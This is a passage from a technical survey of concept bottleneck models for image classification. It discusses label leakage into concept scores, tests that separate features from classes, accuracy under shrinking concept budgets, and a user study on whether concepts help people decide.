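| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

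Going from the whole image to patches of 33 × 33 pixels lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only five. Most of the extra information about the species therefore came from a wider view of the bird and its surroundings. Some of that information is legitimate, since a small patch can't show the shape of a wing, so the 29 points aren't all leakage. The networks may also differ in more than patch size.

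Even with small patches, a score did not always come from the right part of the bird. With species-level labels, 80% of the tested scores for head features peaked near the correct part, compared with only 18% for body features. The model often used the head to predict features of the body, wings and tail, because the head is a good clue to the species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head features and 46% for body features.

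Blurring the relevant part gave similar evidence about the concept embedding model. Its concept score fell by only 0.034 on a 0-to-1 scale, barely more than when the researchers blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores would give a reader almost no reason for the change.

The audit covered shared, human-annotated attributes, so it isn't a direct test of LaBo or other class-specific pools. But it shows that sharing concepts across classes doesn't prevent leakage when all images of a class have the same concept labels. Class-specific labelling, as in VLG-CBM, goes further by also labelling a feature 0 for other species that have it.

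### When a class-specific concept is fair evidence

A concept that scores highly for only one class is not necessarily leaking the class label. If only airplanes have a fuselage, then recognising a fuselage is a good reason to predict an airplane. Birdwatchers rely on features found in only one species, and a classifier should be allowed to do the same.

Parisini and colleagues' measure accounts for this, because it subtracts the information that the real feature provides. But it can't distinguish a detector for a unique feature from a detector for the class. Suppose only one of four equally common species has a red bill, and the bill is visible in every photograph. Knowing whether the bill is red provides 0.81 bits about the species. A detector that ignores the bill and recognises the species also provides 0.81 bits. Measured leakage is zero in both cases, even though the second detector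 is wrongly named "red bill".

Another reply is that some leakage may be useful when the concepts leave out something important. Saralajew and colleagues cite Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that, in that case, a model may need some leakage to be both accurate and correctable by people, provided the leakage stays in the right place. Debole and colleagues also note that, in some settings, leakage has made models more robust when people correct the models' concepts.

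Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of the danger. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the aggressiveness score also encodes clues about spread, a doctor who corrects that score also changes those clues and may get a worse recommendation.

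The two positions are easier to reconcile if the extra information has a separate path through the model. Post-hoc concept bottlenecks can add a direct connection from the image embedding to the prediction, alongside the concepts. Yang and colleagues found that this connection raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 56.0% to 69.9%. They object that it undermines interpretability, and it is true that the concepts no longer explain the whole prediction. But a user can at least see that the concepts account for 56.0% and that the other 13.9 points depend on something unnamed, which they couldn't see if the same information leaked into the concept scores.

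### Tests that separate a feature from a class

The most useful images are those where the feature and the class come apart. For a concept such as "black cap", a feature detector and a class detector should behave as follows:

| | Cap visible | Cap out of view or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic tern | both high | feature detector low, class detector high |
| Another species | feature detector high, class detector low | both low |

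VLG-CBM's labels are wrong in the lower left cell because they mark visible caps on other species as absent. Annotating every image for every class's concepts fixes this, but it can take a lot of compute. De Santis and colleagues estimate that running the object detector this way on ImageNet would take about 300 GPU-days.

Their own method avoids this by annotating only about 1,000 images per concept. Half strongly activate the concept. The other half don't, and half of those are chosen because they look similar to the first group. Both groups include images from different classes. GPT-4.1 labels the images in grids of 25 for about $0.14 per concept, so LaBo's 10,000 phrases for CUB would cost around $1,400.

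The labels would be far from perfect. With reference pictures, GPT-4.1 agreed with CUB's human answers 69.46% of the time, and showing it one image at a time raised this to 74.00%. Some disagreements are errors by the human annotators. More worryingly, the model may recognise the species and fill in its typical features, which would put class information back into the labels. Checking its answers on photographs where the feature is hidden would reveal this.

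De Santis and colleagues replaced concept names with nonsense, a test that requires no human labels. If accuracy stays the same after the whole system is retrained, the meanings of the concepts weren't needed for the prediction. If accuracy falls, the meanings help, but the real concepts may still leak the class label.

Correcting concepts by hand is a less reliable test. Parisini and colleagues note that a fall in accuracy after correction clearly indicates leakage in a standard bottleneck, but an improvement doesn't prove its absence. On CUB, the result also depends on where the corrections come from. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* reported 88.71% accuracy after correcting 16 attributes, far above the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues got from all 112 answers for individual photographs. The corrections almost certainly came from species-level labels, so each one gave the model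 information about the species as well as about the bird in the photograph.

For a feature found in only one species, the lower left cell of the table is empty. Annotating more species can't fill it, because none of them has the feature. The remaining test is to compare photographs of the same species with the feature visible and hidden, or to blur the feature and see whether the score falls. CUB makes this possible for many attributes because it marks the positions of 15 body parts. The test is harder for a phrase such as "small white bird with a black cap", because blurring the head hides the cap but leaves the bird's size and colour as clues.

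## How does accuracy change as the concept budget shrinks?

As the concept budget shrinks, accuracy usually falls slowly at first and then steeply. Where the steep part begins depends on how similar the classes are, how many labelled images are available and how well the remaining concepts fit the task.

### LaBo from 50 phrases per class to one

Yang and colleagues trained LaBo with five different numbers of concepts per class. The table gives average accuracy (%) over 11 datasets, with a linear probe for comparison.

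| Concepts per class (k) | 1 training image per class | 4 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63.03 | 71.88 | 79.10 | 85.71 |
| 25 | 61.72 | 71.39 | 79.04 | 85.26 |
| 10 | 58.00 | 69.90 | 77.43 | 84.66 |
| 5 | 52.54 | 67.22 | 75.62 | 83.83 |
| 1 | 41.89 | 61.76 | 69.61 | 78.95 |
| Linear probe | 51.69 | 72.33 | 81.53 | 87.38 |

With all the training images, accuracy falls by 1.9 points when the budget shrinks from 50 phrases per class to five, and by another 4.9 points when it shrinks from five to one. With a single training image per class, the same two cuts reduce accuracy by 10.5 and 10.7 points.

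The last column is flat partly because most of these bottlenecks are still large. With one phrase per class, ImageNet has 1,000 concepts, more than the 768 dimensions of the image embedding. With ten per class, seven of the 11 datasets exceed 768 concepts, and random words also do well at those sizes. The average also mixes very different budgets, since k = 1 means 1,000 concepts for ImageNet but only seven for HAM10000, a skin-lesion dataset.

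Accuracy falls faster in the first column because LaBo's weights barely move from their starting values, so each class's total is close to an average of the CLIP scores for its own phrases. CLIP may score a single phrase inaccurately, but averaging over 50 phrases partly cancels the errors. In this setting, LaBo beats the linear probe with five phrases per class but not with one.

### Where the curve levels off

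Gong and colleagues varied PCBM-ReD's total concept budget and averaged accuracy over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB. They describe accuracy as reasonable with 50 concepts and nearly saturated at 300. Three hundred concepts span at most 300 of the embedding's 768 dimensions, so the other dimensions apparently add little to average accuracy on these datasets.

They also conclude that the necessary size doesn't depend on the number of classes. The curve is weak evidence for this because it averages datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes. Accuracy could level off early on CIFAR-10 while it keeps improving on CUB. Task difficulty clearly matters, since AnyBottle stopped at 34 concepts for ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes but used 447 for seven kinds of skin lesion.

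In the same experiment, PCBM-ReD's own concepts, which come from patterns in the image encoder, gave higher accuracy than phrases from a language model or common words from the dictionary WordNet, with the same selection method. The saturation point therefore depends on the concept pool and scoring method, and another bottleneck may need more than 300 concepts.

### Ranked and random concepts at the same size

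An accuracy curve for one selection method can't separate the effect of having fewer concepts from the effect of choosing them well. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares ranked and random concepts at several set sizes. Its model, MM-CBM, has no final linear layer. One trained layer turns an image into a list of concept scores, and another turns a class name into a list of the same length. The model sets negative scores to zero, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the five largest products. It then scales the totals and predicts the class with the highest one.

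The concepts were ranked by their average score over all the class names, using a model trained on the full vocabulary. The model was then retrained on either the top-ranked concepts or a random set of the same size. In a third version, the top-ranked concepts were kept but the model was not retrained.

| Dataset | Concepts | Ranked, retrained | Random, retrained | Ranked, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
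| CUB | 50 | 38.62% | 10.92% | 10.10% |
| CUB | 100 | 48.08% | 24.25% | 18.76% |
| CUB | 200 | 60.16% | 65.54% | 48.62% |
| CUB | 300 | 70.74% | 72.44% | 68.43% |
| CUB | 370 (all) | 76.46% | | |
| ImageNet | 500 | 69.33% | 64.69% | 63.93% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 77.54% | 74.61% | 76.56% |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 80.38% | 80.01% | 81.75% |
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 80.89% | 81.51% | 81.76% |
| ImageNet | 4,751 (all) | 81.74% | | |

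On CUB, ranked concept sets beat random ones by 27.70 points with 50 concepts and 23.83 with 100, but random sets are ahead at 200 and 300. On ImageNet, ranked sets lead by less than five points at 500 concepts and by almost nothing at 2,000. Accuracy on CUB is still rising at 300 concepts, where PCBM-ReD's average over three datasets was almost flat.

Shi and colleagues explain the reversal on CUB by measuring the share of photographs that show at least one of the remaining concepts, according to the training labels. The top 50 concepts cover 44.80% of photographs, while 50 random ones cover 22.59%. At 300 concepts, random sets cover more, 94.15% against 88.64%. The ranking scores each concept separately, so it probably picks common concepts that appear in the same photographs and leaves some species without any.

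Coverage is only part of the explanation. One hundred random concepts cover about as many photographs as the top 50, at 46.56%, but their accuracy is 14 points lower. The ranked concepts must also be more useful for telling species apart.

Two features of the experiment make the CUB figures less reliable. MM-CBM gets its training labels much as VLG-CBM does, by checking each image only for the concepts listed for its class. If a small set drops all the concepts listed for a species, no photograph of that species can have a positive label, even if the bird shows some of the remaining features. The steep fall in accuracy may therefore be partly due to the labelling. Shi and colleagues also give one figure for each random set, and the figures jump by 41 points between 100 and 200 concepts, so a different random draw might move the crossover.

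### Why a good choice matters more for similar classes

A large random set of concepts is likely to include at least one that helps separate any given pair of classes. Suppose only two concepts in a pool of 370 separate two sparrow species. A random set of 50 misses both about 75% of the time, while a set of 300 misses both 4% of the time. If 30 concepts could separate the pair, as might be true of a whale and a motorcycle, a random set of 50 would miss all of them 1% of the time.

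This fits the table above, where ranking adds 24 points on CUB and five on ImageNet when there are half as many concepts as classes. It also fits LM4CV's results with 32 concepts, where using image labels to choose phrases helped far more on CUB than on CIFAR-100.

The choice of concepts matters more when there are few training images. A linear layer can partly compensate for weak concepts by combining them, but it needs examples to learn how. This is consistent with LaBo's results, where the lead of selected concepts over random phrases shrank as the number of training images grew.

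### What theory predicts about small sets and few images

*A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2024) analyses a tradeoff between two kinds of error. Estimation error comes from learning weights from a limited number of images, and it tends to grow with the number of weights. Misspecification error comes from the part of the best classifier that the concepts can't express. Removing concepts tends to lower estimation error but can raise misspecification error.

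Their Theorem 1 assumes embeddings with d numbers that vary equally in every direction. The target is an exact linear function of the embedding, with weights w, and least squares estimates it from n images. Let R₀ be the expected squared error of a fit on the full embedding, and ε the squared length of the part of w outside the space that the K concepts span. The error with concepts is

R = [1 − n(d − K) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] R₀ + n [1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] ε.

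When ε = 0, the concepts can express the whole target, and smaller sets do better. For d = 512 and n = 100, the coefficient of R₀ is 0.82 with 50 concepts and 0.92 with 300. The coefficient of ε doesn't depend on K, but it rises from 0.35 with 100 images to 0.95 with 400, so leaving out a useful direction hurts more when there is more data.

The formula matches a procedure that fits a classifier to the full embedding and then deletes everything outside the concepts' span. It doesn't quite describe a bottleneck trained on concept scores. With 50 noise-free images, 50 independent concepts and ε = 0, such a bottleneck would recover the target exactly, but the formula still gives a positive error. The procedure it matches is closer to pruning than to retraining, and on CUB pruning and retraining differed by about 29 points with 50 concepts.

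Ordinary regression theory gives a simpler result for a layer trained on the scores. If the embedding's entries are independent standard normal variables and n is greater than K + 1, the expected error is

ε (n − 1) / (n − K − 1).

With 200 images, the multiplier of ε is 1.34 for 50 concepts and 4.06 for 150, so the larger set does better only if its ε is less than a third of the smaller set's. With 2,000 images, the multipliers are 1.03 and 1.08, so an ε just over 5% lower is enough.

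Using CLIP ViT-B/32 and concepts from GPT-4, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar found that on CIFAR-10, sets of fewer than 100 concepts did better with few training images, and sets of more than 200 did better with many. They recommend discarding doubtful concepts more aggressively when data are scarce.

LaBo's table shows the opposite pattern, because 50 phrases per class did best even with one image per class. The theory assumes that the layer learns its weights from scratch, whereas in LaBo an extra phrase comes with a useful starting weight, so the theory is a better guide to bottlenecks that start with random or zero weights.

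Leaving out concepts can also help when the test images differ from the training images. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar trained classifiers on photos of cats and dogs, with one animal mostly indoors and the other mostly outdoors, then changed the mixture at test time. They checked by hand that no concept described the setting. The bottleneck was more accurate than a classifier on the full embedding, especially when the training set was most unbalanced. They didn't vary the number of concepts in this test, so the benefit may come from which concepts they left out rather than how many.

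### Five weights per class or five concepts in total

Comparing methods fairly requires deciding what to hold equal. The Number of Effective Concepts, from Srivastava and colleagues, is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

NEC = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0],

where N is the number of classes and Wᵢⱼ is the weight that class i gives to concept j. If three species each use two out of four concepts, NEC is 2, though a person auditing the model still has up to four concepts to check.

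There are two ways to reach a low NEC. One is to shrink the vocabulary and let every class use all of it, which makes NEC equal to K. The other is to keep a large vocabulary and train the final layer with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Srivastava and colleagues compared methods at an NEC of 5, using the ResNet-50 version of CLIP:

| Method | How it reaches an NEC of 5 | CIFAR-10 | CUB | ImageNet |
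|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM4CV | five concepts in total | 53.72% | 3.63% | 3.77% |
| Random directions | sparse weights | 67.55% | 25.37% | 18.04% |
| LaBo | sparse weights | 78.69% | 41.97% | 24.27% |
| Label-Free CBM | sparse weights | 84.05% | 31.35% | 52.88% |
| VLG-CBM | sparse weights | 88.55% | 60.38% | 59.74% |

LM4CV does worse than random directions here, but it has far less information. It must distinguish 200 bird species using the same five scores, while the random model can use a different five of its 512 directions for each species. The comparison is fair for a user who wants a short explanation of each class, but it would mislead one who wants a short list of concepts to audit, because five weights for each of 200 species can involve up to 1,000 concepts.

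Pruning a trained model is different because the remaining weights don't adjust to the removal of the others. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class, as in their test of LaBo, predictions changed on 49.21% of images for Label-Free CBM and 98.34% for LM4CV. The CUB results for MM-CBM show that pruning can also make a small vocabulary look worse than it is. On ImageNet, however, MM-CBM lost no accuracy when pruning removed more than half of its concepts.

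Shi and colleagues also report average accuracy over four datasets at an NEC of 5, with 71.08% for MM-CBM and 68.60% for VLG-CBM. But for MM-CBM, five is the number of products that count towards a class's total on one image, and those products can change from image to image. VLG-CBM's five are weights that stay the same for every image, so MM-CBM has more freedom.

MM-CBM also shows that a decision can use far fewer concepts than the vocabulary contains. On ImageNet, the model reached 81.74% accuracy with its usual five concepts per decision and 79.16% with only the three that contributed most. Those three came from a vocabulary of 4,751 concepts, however, and retraining the model with only the 500 top-ranked concepts lowered accuracy to 69.33%.

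### One score for accuracy and size

Zhao and colleagues combine accuracy and vocabulary size in a measure called concept-efficient accuracy:

CEA = ACC / (log_b K)^0.25, with b = ⌈log₂ N⌉.

ACC is accuracy, K is the total number of concepts, N is the number of classes, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The base b is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could give every class a different combination of answers.

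For ImageNet, N = 1,000, so b = 10. LaBo uses 50,000 concepts and reaches 72.1% accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' test. The base-10 logarithm of 50,000 is 4.70, and the fourth root of 4.70 is 1.472, so the CEA is 72.1 / 1.472 = 49.0%.

The penalty for size is mild. At the same accuracy, a list 100 times shorter, with 500 concepts, would raise the score by only about seven points, to 56.3%. A model with 500 concepts could be nine points less accurate than LaBo and still get the same score. This tradeoff depends on the exponent of 0.25, whose value does not come from information theory.

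The bound b also assumes that concepts are binary. CLIP scores are not, so a bottleneck can work with fewer than b concepts. When it has fewer, its CEA is higher than its accuracy. For example, Yan and colleagues' bottleneck with four phrases for CUB was 12.98% accurate but would have a CEA of 14.4%. With a single concept, the CEA formula divides by zero.

### A retest on one image encoder

Zhao and colleagues also retested earlier methods on 11 datasets with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and the same data splits. Besides the methods above, they included DN-CBM, which finds concepts with a sparse autoencoder, and Res-CBM, which adds concepts step by step to explain what the current set misses. Some of their published averages don't match their results for the individual datasets, so the last column gives means recalculated from those results.

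| Method | Average number of concepts | Published average accuracy | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Res-CBM | 291 | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Partially Shared CBM | 545 | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| Label-Free CBM | 718 | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 732 | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| LM4CV | 873 | 73.4% | 72.2% |
| LaBo | 7,900 | 72.8% | 75.1% |
| DN-CBM | 8,192 | 77.3% | 76.3% |

The discrepancy affects the comparison between LaBo and LM4CV. LM4CV has a slightly higher published average accuracy with about a ninth as many concepts, but LaBo was more accurate on all 11 datasets. This is consistent with Yan and colleagues' finding that LM4CV was more accurate when both methods had the same budget and the same kind of linear layer. LaBo's extra concepts seem to improve its accuracy somewhat.

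Across methods, the number of concepts is a poor predictor of accuracy. Partially Shared CBM, with 545 concepts, is the most accurate, while Label-Free CBM, with 718, is six points behind. The methods also differ in how they are trained. LaBo uses CLIP's scores unchanged and trains only the final layer, but Partially Shared CBM and VLG-CBM also train a layer to predict concepts, using labels that depend on the image's class. Some of their lead could therefore come from label leakage. Zhao and colleagues also tuned their method's merging threshold and its limit on exclusive concepts.

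The candidate pool adds further variation. Shi and colleagues ran the same prompts five times to generate concepts for CIFAR-100. On average, two runs shared only 48% of the concepts in their combined list, even with close synonyms counted as matches. A selector's lead of a point or two could therefore come from a lucky pool. A fair test would give all selectors the same pool, budget, scores and final training, then repeat the comparison with new pools.

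### Do concepts help people decide?

Small concept sets are supposed to help people use a classifier, but accuracy curves don't measure that. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in two studies with 705 participants. In one, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they sorted photographs from CUB into two species of sparrow. Each bottleneck had six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

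Each participant classified ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. One group worked without the model, a second saw its predicted label, and a third saw the label and the concepts. A fourth group could also change the concepts and watch the prediction update.

In the email study, people were 76% accurate on their own, 81% with the label and 83% with the concepts, whether the concepts were fixed or editable. People did better with all three kinds of support than alone, but the difference between 81% and 83% was not statistically significant. Concepts helped more on emails the model got wrong, where people who saw fixed concepts were 68% accurate, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

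Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts can improve on a label alone, but only when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively interact with the model. The last condition is the hardest to interpret because one analysis excludes participants who could change concepts but never did, and those who did may simply have been more careful.

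They also found signs that wrongly detected concepts reduce people's trust in the model. This is a concern for bottlenecks built on CLIP scores, because CLIP may make more mistakes than their concept detectors, which learned the same concepts from human annotations. They limited the bottlenecks to six concepts to reduce participants' mental effort and never varied that number, so it remains unknown whether people would do better or worse with 30.
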